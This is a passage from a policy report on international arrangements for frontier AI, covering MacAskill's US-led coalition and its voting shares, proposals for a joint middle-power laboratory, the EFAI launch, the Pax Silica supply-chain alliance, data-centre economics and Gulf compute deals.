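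Countries that stay outside would be "in good standing" if they could verify that they had not trained above the limit without permission and had not attacked members by cyber or other means. Besides restricted API access, they would receive part of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members could buy frontier chips. A country that lost its good standing would be excluded from all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants good standing to be worth more to an outsider than anything it could gain by racing or stealing the weights.

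### Counting the votes

The plan ties voting power to ownership, which it divides in advance. The United States gets 52 per cent, and the eight other founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but shares held by companies carry no votes.

The United States has 52 per cent of the vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so it can pass them alone, and nothing can pass without it. Major decisions need two thirds of the vote. They include the choice of company to build AGI, the limits on the values and rules given to the AI, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights, judgements of good standing, and changes to the treaty. Starting a larger training run is not on the list, so the United States could apparently set the pace of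 training by itself, as long as the project kept to its agreed safety policy.

If all the shares carry votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision, or about 31 per cent of the votes it doesn't hold. The extra 12.5 points it needed at Intelsat were also about 31 per cent of the non-American votes, so on paper the allies would have roughly the influence they had in 1964. With all eight other founders, the United States has 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two thirds required. If one founder refuses, the rest can fall short, and the United States then needs support from other members. The nine founders can outvote the rest of the world even if China buys the whole 23 per cent.

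These results change if some shares carry no vote. Companies may own a large part of the 23 per cent, and it is unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table assumes that only voting shares count towards the two thirds.

| Shares that carry votes | Total, in percentage points of ownership | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
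|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except those of countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 points for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | none |

If companies, which have no vote, bought the entire 23 per cent, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could take every major decision alone, including rewriting the treaty. If countries in good standing have no vote either, the United States could do this once companies own 12 of the 23 percentage points. It might also be able to do so on the project's first day, before anyone has bought any of those shares. Many of the companies rich enough to buy in are American, and their purchases would increase the US share of the vote without increasing its shareholding.

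MacAskill's proposal would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. However the shares were sold, the United States would have to persuade five allies, and any four could block a decision. The draft treaty leaves this rule out and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Allied governments that negotiated from the draft would need to restore the rule, because without it they might have no power to block decisions.

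### Why the two sides might sign

The plan could turn a lead that the United States might lose into a monopoly that it largely controls. Partners would share the cost and promise American buyers priority access to scarce chips, and they might agree to sell the most advanced chips only to the project. The project could keep the goodwill of foreign researchers, and some American scientists who would hesitate to join a purely national project might join this one and accept its strict security.

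MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form their own coalition first and then negotiate with Washington as a group, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could also apply pressure by making threats. Countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. Governments could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival programme like Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

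Most of these threats would hurt the countries that made them. An ally that sold its best equipment to China would be helping the rival it fears most, and one that bombed an American data centre would be at war with the United States. MacAskill acknowledges that such moves are far outside present politics, but he argues that governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all power without a share in it. The threats also need less credibility because the demands are small. The United States would keep control of most decisions and give up only the freedom to make the most important ones alone. Allies have a reason to join because they would have no vote and no claim on the profits if Washington or its companies built AGI without them.

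How much the United States would concede depends on how much its leaders expect AI to change. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is one of the better arguments for the project, but private investors can already supply a great deal of money. If they expect AI to improve itself so fast that the economy doubles every year, they would concede far more to get secure chips and willing partners. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that an agreement is more likely under the second, so he wants the plan ready in case opinion changes suddenly.

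### Bureaucracy, security and concentrated power

MacAskill thinks an American-led coalition is the best feasible way to govern the move to superintelligence, but he is not confident in this view. His main reservations are that the arrangement would be very unusual, might make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies, and could concentrate power.

A bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors or, through incompetence, lose control of its AI. The plan limits this danger by contracting out the research and letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone, and Intelsat's record suggests that this structure can work quickly. But Intelsat had a well-defined engineering task and no rival close behind. The draft treaty makes the choice of which company trains the next model a major decision rather than an ordinary one, and an AI project with a three-month lead could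 lose it during a single dispute over that choice.

More participants would also weaken security, because each would have its own officials and data centres to protect. A coalition limited to the Five Eyes would be easier to secure, as Forethought noted in its study of Intelsat, but it would exclude the Netherlands and the other chip countries, which give the coalition much of its bargaining power. Under the plan, members would accept the extra risk and set up very strong protection against theft, with encrypted weights divided among the founders and off-switches in several capitals.

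Concentrated power is the hardest problem, because the plan concentrates power on purpose. MacAskill wants a monopoly to end the race and a coalition to stop any one country from using that monopoly to dominate the rest. He argues that each partner would insist on checks because it would fear the others. He also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is safer than a single leader picked at random. But where the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, it can decide ordinary matters alone, whatever the median leader wants.

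Whether the coalition would make abuse of power less likely therefore depends on what it replaces. A purely American government project would have no foreign vetoes, so even weak vetoes would be an improvement. Regulated private companies compete with one another and answer to a government that does not own them. Amodei worries that advanced AI can't safely be entrusted entirely to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. Merging the leading companies' frontier work into one government-owned project would remove some of those checks, and the allies' votes would have to make up for them.

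The allies' votes might also lose value over time. Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty is interim, and the members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The allies of the 1960s wanted a second negotiation because they expected to catch up with American technology. Even if the United States kept its word, it might need today's allies' chips and scientists less after AGI. These allies would do better to secure their vetoes in the first treaty than to count on winning them in the second.

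## A joint laboratory without the United States

In a project led by the United States, the allies would own a minority share of the result and might lose their vetoes. Middle powers could instead build a frontier model among themselves that no American administration could take away, but they would have to do it without the American companies that have the expertise. The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models made the idea more urgent.

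### The Oxford Blueprint

The case for such a laboratory predates the suspension. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that a partnership of middle powers can produce frontier models and is essential to its members' sovereignty, democratic values, prosperity and security. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the memo in November 2025. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

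The claim that a partnership is essential starts from a dilemma. If a country runs its economy on American or Chinese models, the supplier could copy its data, hold back the best versions or cut it off. If it limits its use of foreign AI to stay independent, it falls behind in productivity, science and military strength. Few countries could fund a national champion that keeps up. Open-weight models are only a partial solution, because some licences forbid military use, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing the weights once the models could help people build weapons.

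This has not happened yet. According to the memo, some open models were only three months behind in certain abilities, close to Raschka's figure for December 2026. But the best open models are Chinese, and a change of policy in Beijing could end their supply. For now, a joint laboratory looks more like insurance than a necessity, and whether to build one depends on how much it would cost.

The claim that a partnership is feasible depends on whether its members can pool compute, researchers and data, and choose the right technical bets. The argument about compute is the simplest. A model costs more to run as its users increase, but training it costs the same for one country or for ten, so partners can split a bill that each would otherwise pay in full. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that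 the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Ten equal partners would pay about $2.1 billion each for that cluster.

These projections assume that past growth continues, by a factor of 2.4 a year for training runs and 1.9 for clusters, a method that is unreliable according to the memo. The method puts the leading training run of 2026 at $1.1 billion, whereas Amodei had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion. A laboratory also has to pay for failed experiments and then for the next generation of models. The partners would also start with few AI chips. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 processors, about 7 per cent of the American total.

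More chips are coming, but later than the memo assumed. It projected five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 chips, by 2027. The EU offered €10 billion towards seven gigafactories only in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager has a more ambitious target, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). The group wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, three times the EU share given in the Blueprint.

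The memo's main evidence about the supply of researchers is a count of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning on Google Scholar. Of these, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of them with good salaries, plenty of compute and a cause they believe in. The count overstates the talent available to the partnership, because it includes people who grew up elsewhere even if they moved to California long ago. Citations also measure published work, while much of the skill of training a frontier model is unpublished and held by engineers at a few companies. The memo makes a stronger case for treating people as a scarce input. It cites Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but seemed to struggle to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

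Data is probably the smallest obstacle, since most of the data used to train a frontier model is already public. Expert labelling and annotation are the expensive part, and American companies buy them on a huge scale. Partners could share that cost and add data of their own, and some firms might contribute data in return for preferential access to the models.

The technical bets are meant to make up for having less money. Partners would share the costly first stage of training, in which a model learns from general data, and then build different systems on the resulting model. They would look for advances that don't depend on matching American scale, especially in reliability, because many valuable industries won't adopt AI widely until they can trust and control it. The memo's examples of achieving more with fewer resources are DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, though by its own account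 both performed below the frontier. A better method also helps only until a larger rival copies it, and an American company with ten times the compute could apply it at ten times the scale.

### How the partnership would work

The laboratory would have a few core sites, fewer than its member countries, so that each had enough researchers and chips to do serious work. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff. They might receive equal rights to the models, or rights in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee the project but let its appointed leaders act quickly, without the long search for consensus that has slowed some international ventures. Other countries could join as research partners with a smaller role.

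Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to minimise its use of computing that foreigners own or host. It could rent at first, but an owner with physical access to the machines might tamper with a model or cut off the service. Buying the machines would still leave the partnership dependent on American companies, which sell most of the advanced chips, as the memo acknowledges.

The safeguards against dangerous AI are less developed. The partnership would make responsible development a formal goal, partly to attract researchers who distrust the private companies. It would also divide decisions among several governments, which would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology from everyone else. But the plan has no counterpart to MAGIC's promise to stop if safety can't be proved. It also doesn't specify its members, budget or voting rule, and it leaves the founders to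 decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

According to the memo, the investment "is not all-or-nothing". A partnership that failed to reach the frontier would still have brought researchers home and built data centres, and its members would know more about the technology they were buying or regulating.

### Leicht's $500 billion project

In *The Moonshot*, an essay written just after the June 2026 suspension, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that a project to make countries sovereign in AI is worth starting only if it can reach the frontier. Leicht assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, that the United States can't be relied on to share them, and that nobody will find a cheaper route than training very large models with methods that already work. If all three assumptions hold, a country without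 a frontier model is at the mercy of those who own one.

Leicht has questioned these assumptions before but thinks the evidence increasingly supports them. The essay estimates what a serious attempt would cost over four years.

| What the project would pay for | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and compensation to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
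| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies and their teams | 25 |
| Temporary computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents during the first 18 months | 3 |

The items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht warns that the estimates for chips and data centres could be far off, but is reasonably confident of the order of magnitude.

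The chips and data centres alone would cost 13 to 15 times as much as the leading cluster that the Blueprint projects for 2028. Much of the difference arises because the Blueprint prices one cluster, while Leicht prices roughly everything that one major American laboratory has scheduled to build. A developer needs far more computing than its final training run uses, because researchers run many experiments first, the later stages of training now take a lot of computing, and AI agents do much of the laboratory's own work. Leicht lowers the estimate slightly by assuming that the project would have few customers to serve in its early years.

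The project would be organised like a private AI company, with about seven founders and some 3,000 technical staff. Most of the engineers would come from the American laboratories and bring unpublished techniques with them. Leicht compares this to industrial espionage. It may soon stop working, because the companies are separating their teams and relying more on AI. Each government would appoint a senior political figure to explain the project at home and pass on its firm requirements, but not to take part in the technical work. The public would bear the early risk and own the company, and could sell part of it later.

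Leicht expects the coalition to consist of the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea have more to offer than most, but they depend heavily on Washington, which could tempt them away with data centres or exemptions from export controls. They would get an open invitation instead. To discourage departures, each member would irrevocably commit most of its money, talent and infrastructure in advance.

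The hardest part would be buying American chips for a project meant to end dependence on America. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to stop supplying things American AI depends on, above all ASML's machines, if Washington blocks the sales. The United States would only have to let Nvidia keep selling to a willing customer, and Nvidia would have its own reasons to lobby for that. But the threat would be weaker without South Korea, which makes much of the world's advanced memory. The threat also relies on Americans not taking the project seriously. Once the laboratory came close to the frontier, Washington would have more reason to block the sales, and the project would most need the threat to work.

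If everything went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of starting. It would then need customers. Governments would buy from it first, and the coalition might have to use protectionist measures to push private firms towards its models, which would hurt those firms if the models were worse than competing ones.

### Whether second place is worth having

Leicht argues against the half measure of building a "fast-follower", a company that stays a few months behind the frontier at much lower cost. If the United States withholds its best models, the follower can't learn from them, and its second-best model is no match for the American ones. If the United States keeps selling, a country can import the best model and spend the money on using it well instead.

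This leaves out the situation that prompted the essay, in which the United States cut off access only temporarily. During such an interruption, a hospital or a ministry would be much better off with a domestic model three months behind than with none, and a government that had one could hold out for better terms. Leicht concedes that followers slightly weaken American developers' bargaining power and are useful where the frontier doesn't matter, and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy.

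The disagreement with the Blueprint is mostly about the laboratory's purpose. If governments fear a rival with overwhelming military AI, a model weaker than the rival's gives them little protection, and Leicht is right that a compromise budget could be wasted. If they mainly fear interruptions and high prices, a cheaper project gives them much of what they want, but cheap open-weight models would also give them some of it. The case for a large joint laboratory is therefore strongest when governments fear a military rival, which is also when the laboratory would be most expensive.

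Leicht doesn't expect governments to pay. Leicht offers the essay as either a plan or a demonstration that the plan is hopeless, and thinks that "in the real world, none of this will happen". For now, Leicht would prefer that allies negotiate access to American models and make the United States more dependent on them.

### What Airbus shows

Supporters often call the idea an "Airbus for AI". The Public AI Network, which campaigns for publicly controlled AI, used the phrase as the title of a 2025 paper. Abecassis and colleagues adapted that paper's comparison of the ways a country can get frontier AI. Leicht finds the idea attractive because the public would take the early risk and own a valuable company afterwards.

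French and German companies founded Airbus in 1970, with government backing, to compete with American airliner makers. No single European country could afford to develop a full range of aircraft, so several governments lent money that Airbus would repay from sales. Its first airliner entered service in 1974. In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

Airbus's record supports the Blueprint in several ways. Governments outside the leading country broke into an industry with enormous fixed costs and few sellers, and kept paying for decades before they caught up. They did so while buying American parts, including the General Electric engines on the first Airbus. The project also survived the British government's withdrawal in 1969. A British company stayed on to build the wings, and Britain rejoined as a full partner ten years later.

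Airbus had more time than an AI laboratory would. An airliner stays in production for decades, so a good aircraft that arrived years after Boeing's could still sell. A model that arrives a year late may have to compete with free ones. American laboratories also now use their best models to build the next ones, an advantage Boeing did not get from its airliners. Europe had firms with long experience of building airliners, but it has no frontier AI laboratory. Airbus is good evidence that European governments can persist with an expensive joint project, but weak evidence of whether they can catch a competitor that is speeding up.

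### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven EU countries have agreed to create a joint laboratory. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, together with the European Commission. The Élysée's communiqué, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing power than universities can provide.

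The first phase is to provide more than €1 billion. The communiqué attributes €800 million of this, spread over five years, to founding private partners, although some press accounts suggest that the seven governments are putting up the money. The laboratory is meant to strengthen European sovereignty, but its founding partners include an American chip designer, AMD, as well as Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl supermarkets.

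The governments' main contribution will be time on public computers. They are "planning" to supply 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. A GPU hour is one AI chip used for an hour, so this equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, fewer than half the number in Jupiter, Germany's largest public supercomputer. Leicht's project would have about 260 times as many chips as the governments plan to supply, and would pay its seven founders a total of roughly twice EFAI's starting budget.

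EFAI does not yet have its legal form. Its founders want it to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which three or more EU countries can set up to run a joint project. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. EU law requires an EDIC to let other member states join on fair and reasonable terms, so the group of seven could grow. EFAI is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, sits on its advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

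Accounts of the research differ. Telecompaper describes a laboratory that will work on frontier AI models. The communiqué lists its research plans under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models" and mentions breakthroughs, open science and new start-ups. It does not commit to matching the best existing systems. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of French press coverage, mentions new designs such as models of the physical world. EFAI therefore seems intended to look for the successor to today's models, though it may train large models as experiments.

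The laboratory is therefore a joint research project that could become joint development. Several governments will support and presumably oversee it together, but they have not committed to training a frontier model or settled who would own one. A modest budget is defensible for the stated purpose, because countries that have studied the alternatives will be better placed if today's methods stop improving, and will lose little money if the bet is wrong. Leicht accepts such bets as part of a larger programme, but thinks a company with far more chips would probably find a new method first.

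EFAI's commitment to open science makes this problem worse, because American and Chinese companies could read about a breakthrough and apply it with far more computing than EFAI has. The commitment should help EFAI recruit academics, and it fits the tradition of CERN. Europe would still benefit from having the people who made the discovery, provided they stayed, but it would not have a lead that it could share among its members or withhold from others.

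Eight large European corporate groups made a separate pledge at the same summit to collaborate on AI projects, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). Their cooperation may give European developers more customers, but it does not create a model that governments jointly own.

### Canada's agreements with Germany and the EU

Canada, which is outside the EU, is an obvious partner for a European laboratory, but its agreements with Europe so far are looser than EFAI. Under the Canada-EU Alliance for the Future, of 30 October 2026, Canadian researchers and start-ups get access to Jupiter and the other supercomputers that the EU helps to fund. Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, points out that even together, Canada and the EU still lag behind the giant data centres in the United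 States.

The agreement provides access but not joint development. It is also the opposite of Leicht's proposal to take Europe's public supercomputers away from their present users and give them to one project. Opening the machines to more researchers and start-ups is good for science in both places, but it leaves less time on each machine for a single large training run.

Canada's technology alliance with Germany is a framework for cooperation and does not commit the two governments to train a model together. The deal between Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, goes further by combining researchers and technology. Leicht already treats the two as a single organisation, and would buy the combined company's best teams for the larger project without keeping its structure, because it has not come close to the frontier. However, the deal is joint development by companies,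 not states. To be sure of access to a model in a crisis, either government would have to rely on contracts and regulation, as with any other private supplier, although this one has a base in each country.

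## Alliances that share the supply chain but not the laboratory

Allied governments can also cooperate on AI without training a model. American companies would keep building the best models, and the allies would jointly secure what those companies need, such as chips, minerals, electricity and sites for data centres. The US State Department leads the largest attempt to organise this, an alliance called Pax Silica.

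The main argument for this approach is that companies and governments are good at different things. American companies already know how to build frontier models, and by Leicht's estimate other countries would have to spend about $500 billion to match one of them. But companies need governments to grant planning permission, settle trade disputes over minerals and stop hostile states from buying ports. The suppliers may also matter more as AI improves, because a project that automates its software research still has to wait for chips and electricity.

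A supply-chain pact is also much easier to sign than a treaty for a joint laboratory, because nobody has to hand over model weights or agree on a voting rule. But the allies would still rely on models that American companies own and the US government can withhold.

### How Pax Silica grew

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. The Hudson Institute (2026) lists six countries that signed the founding declaration with the United States: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* puts Israel among the countries that attended without signing, but later lists include it as a founder. The Netherlands, which builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, attended without signing. Taiwan, which makes those chips, only sent observers,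 as did Canada and the European Union.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* requires very little of the governments that signed it. They "encourage" partnerships at every stage of the supply chain, from refining minerals to making chips and developing frontier models, and recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. The nearest thing to a promise is that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration contains no sums of money, deadlines, votes or penalties. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the European Commission confirmed the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding.

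| When | Who joined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February to mid-June 2026 | India, Finland, Sweden and others | about 15 |
| Late June 2026 | European Union, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama | 24 or 25 |

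Press counts of the late June additions differ. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives nine, which fits Helberg's total of 24. But the State Department's list showed ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which fits the 25 signatories in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a think tank's timeline that runs to August. The higher figure is probably right because it matches the official list.

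Some accounts also give a figure of 35, but that refers to the AI Opportunity Statement, which the State Department published in June. Its signatories favour growth over strict regulation of AI. A country could sign it without joining the supply-chain alliance.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security, and invited members to endorse the pact in San Francisco on the 15th. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists three European complaints about the draft: its vague definitions, the possibility that it would limit the EU's freedom to regulate, and how it used the word "superintelligence". The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, a much broader meaning than most researchers give the word.

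Some objections predated the draft. In June, France had called the alliance an attempt to "colonize Europe." The Dutch government signed that month but worried about subordinating its industrial policy, and ASML in particular, to American foreign policy (Freitas de Sousa, 2026, *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica*). European governments also remembered that Washington had tried to restrict its partners' access to advanced AI before asking them to cooperate more closely on protecting it.

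The ten signatories were the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). None was an EU member. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to follow within days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, but it is unclear whether they did. The more demanding version of Pax Silica therefore started with fewer than half of the alliance's members, and without the Netherlands, which makes the machines that every maker of advanced chips needs.

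The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials, components and knowledge that could give a hostile state a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". They also agreed to protect critical infrastructure, which includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that connect them. These categories could cover almost anything in the chip trade, so the European complaint about vague definitions seems to apply to the signed text too.

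The governments also proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure hubs for supplies
- security and resilience

These groups could make the alliance more useful, because officials who meet regularly can compare export licences or warn one another about a suspicious buyer. But the declaration leaves open how the groups will work and who will pay for them, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out.

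China's official press treats the alliance as a blockade. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) describes it as a small, exclusive circle that politicises the supply chain. Ding Chun, who studies Europe at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Tao that Europeans might have to buy more American products and accept American rules that apply outside the US. Chinese state media have an interest in discouraging European governments from joining, but the Dutch had a similar worry about ASML.

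### What a member gets

Members can attend the summits and propose projects, but they have no guaranteed supply of chips and no right to use a model. When Washington temporarily cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, members could not appeal to the declaration because it gave them no enforceable claim. Countries can also trade without joining. Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips were essential to American AI companies while both governments were outside the alliance.

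The public money is small so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. America's largest technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, which works out to $250 million in a little over three hours.

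The most concrete benefit on offer is faster customs clearance. The State Department has proposed a "Silicon Highway", which would begin in Panama and use AI and cryptographic records to verify cargo. Qualifying shipments would clear customs faster, and inspectors would concentrate on risky ones. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, and applications closed in August. In mid-November there was still no confirmed winner. Even if the system works, it would mainly benefit the shippers that qualify.

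A country might still join because it fears what could happen to outsiders later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in an analysis of India's prospects in Pax Silica, notes that some see the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints against everyone else. Such a club's power would come mostly from export controls on chips, which the United States applies under its own law. Washington could reward members with easier licences, but it could also favour a non-member or tighten the rules for a member without asking the others. Joining may therefore improve a country's chances of getting easier licences, but it doesn't guarantee them.

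Membership can also cause problems at home. The Philippine government has agreed to develop an industrial and data hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, on a site as large as 3,000 football fields. The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against it and tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents fear water and electricity shortages and the displacement of hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Whether the hub is worth these problems depends on the jobs, taxes and access to AI that the government can negotiate, since the declaration does not settle any of them.

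### The Compute Coalition

Pax Silica has no target for how much computing power its members should build or where. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that democracies need a plan for both. They start from how unevenly capacity is spread across the free world. The United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the EU less than 5 per cent. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, at least five times what the EU hosts.

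The paper's evidence comes from a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre, which is large but too small to train a frontier model. The model compares ten countries over twelve years, counting each data centre's construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue. It values an American data centre at about $10 billion over its life. The main finding is that speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks.

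| Change | Loss in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | 550 |
| Electricity prices double | 441 |
| The state withdraws its usual tax incentives | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

Electricity matters less than many people expect because most of the cost is chips and servers, which have similar prices everywhere. Delay matters so much because a full data centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at first. Opening a year late costs less than a year of that revenue, since most of it is delayed rather than lost.

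Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE and the United States therefore rank first and second for returns, and Germany last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that much of the relevant data is private and that the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

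They want governments to concentrate on removing delays and to avoid subsidising a lucrative industry. A project could get a fast-track review if it used clean power or paid for grid improvements. Operators could connect sooner if they agreed to use less electricity when the grid was under strain, or they could run on their own solar power while they waited.

Internationally, members would speed up approvals for one another's investors and develop supplies of the minerals and other inputs that democracies don't control. They would also do joint research on the safety and security of frontier AI, and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host a larger share of the world's data centres, because they think the host countries will shape who controls AI and what values it has. They do not want the world to build data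 centres faster overall.

That argument is much more convincing for the United States than for its partners. The US government has authority over both the companies that train the models and the buildings. A host such as Finland would gain tax revenue and some legal power over the buildings, but no control of the models.

Based on the financial model, a host could get more by bargaining over speed. If opening a year earlier is worth $550 million to a company, a government that can offer this could ask for something valuable in return, such as guaranteed computing time for its universities. Its bargaining power would shrink if its neighbours offered the same speed and asked for less. A coalition that speeds up approvals could therefore weaken each host's position unless its members also agreed on minimum terms.

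The most attractive location in the ranking is not a democracy, which creates another difficulty for a coalition of democracies. Companies seeking the highest returns will keep building in the Gulf. Pax Silica admitted the UAE and Qatar early, which brings their energy and capital into the alliance but makes it poorly suited to ensuring that AI develops under democratic government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would have to persuade democracies to build faster, and some of the delays come from voters who object to the data centres.

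### The Genesis Mission

The United States has been less inclusive in its own AI programme. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, combines the Department of Energy's national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In December 2025 the department named 24 partner organisations. All were American except Accenture, a consulting firm headquartered in Ireland.

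In the same month, Australia and Britain became founding members of Pax Silica. Both also belong to AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States, and the three countries are working together on nuclear-powered submarines and military technologies that include AI. Critics objected that Washington had left even these allies out of the mission. The objection is reasonable, because governments that trust one another with submarine reactors could presumably share some scientific computing. But Washington also had reason for caution because some of the laboratories design nuclear weapons, and it could add foreign partners later. Still, the first list of partners suggests that allies don't gain access to the research by helping to secure the supply chain.

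### What the allies share and what stays in Washington

These arrangements can be compared using the six things that countries can pool.

| | Pax Silica | The Compute Coalition | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their supply | Cooperation on minerals, chipmaking, shipping and enforcement | Joint development of scarce inputs | Each government, over its own exports |
| Data centres | Trusted networks and industrial hubs | Faster approvals for allied investors | The host over land and power, the owner over the chips |
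| Money | A planned US contribution of $250 million | Mostly private investment | The investors, and Congress for the US contribution |
| Researchers | No specific commitment | Joint research on safety and security | Their employers |
| Weights | General encouragement to work together on frontier models | Not among the main proposals | American companies, subject to US law |
| Decisions | Five working groups | Common standards for reporting incidents | American companies and the US government |

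Under both plans, allies share the early stages of production, and the finished models stay under American control. If Pax Silica broke up, the other members would keep the mines, factories and power stations on their soil, and the United States would keep the laboratories and the weights. The breakup would also hurt the United States, mainly because a few members sell things it can't replace quickly. The Netherlands could still withhold ASML's machines, while the Philippines would have to find new tenants for its industrial site.

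## Data centres in the Gulf states

The Gulf states make no advanced chips and employ few frontier researchers, but they have capital, energy and governments that can approve huge construction projects quickly. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia announced plans with the United States and its companies for some of the world's largest data centres, which would run on American chips. The UAE and Qatar joined the Pax Silica alliance in January 2026, but the data-centre deals commit their parties to far more than the alliance's declaration does.

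### The agreement with the UAE

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt data centre campus that would cover ten square miles. Builders describe a data centre's size by the electricity it can use, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

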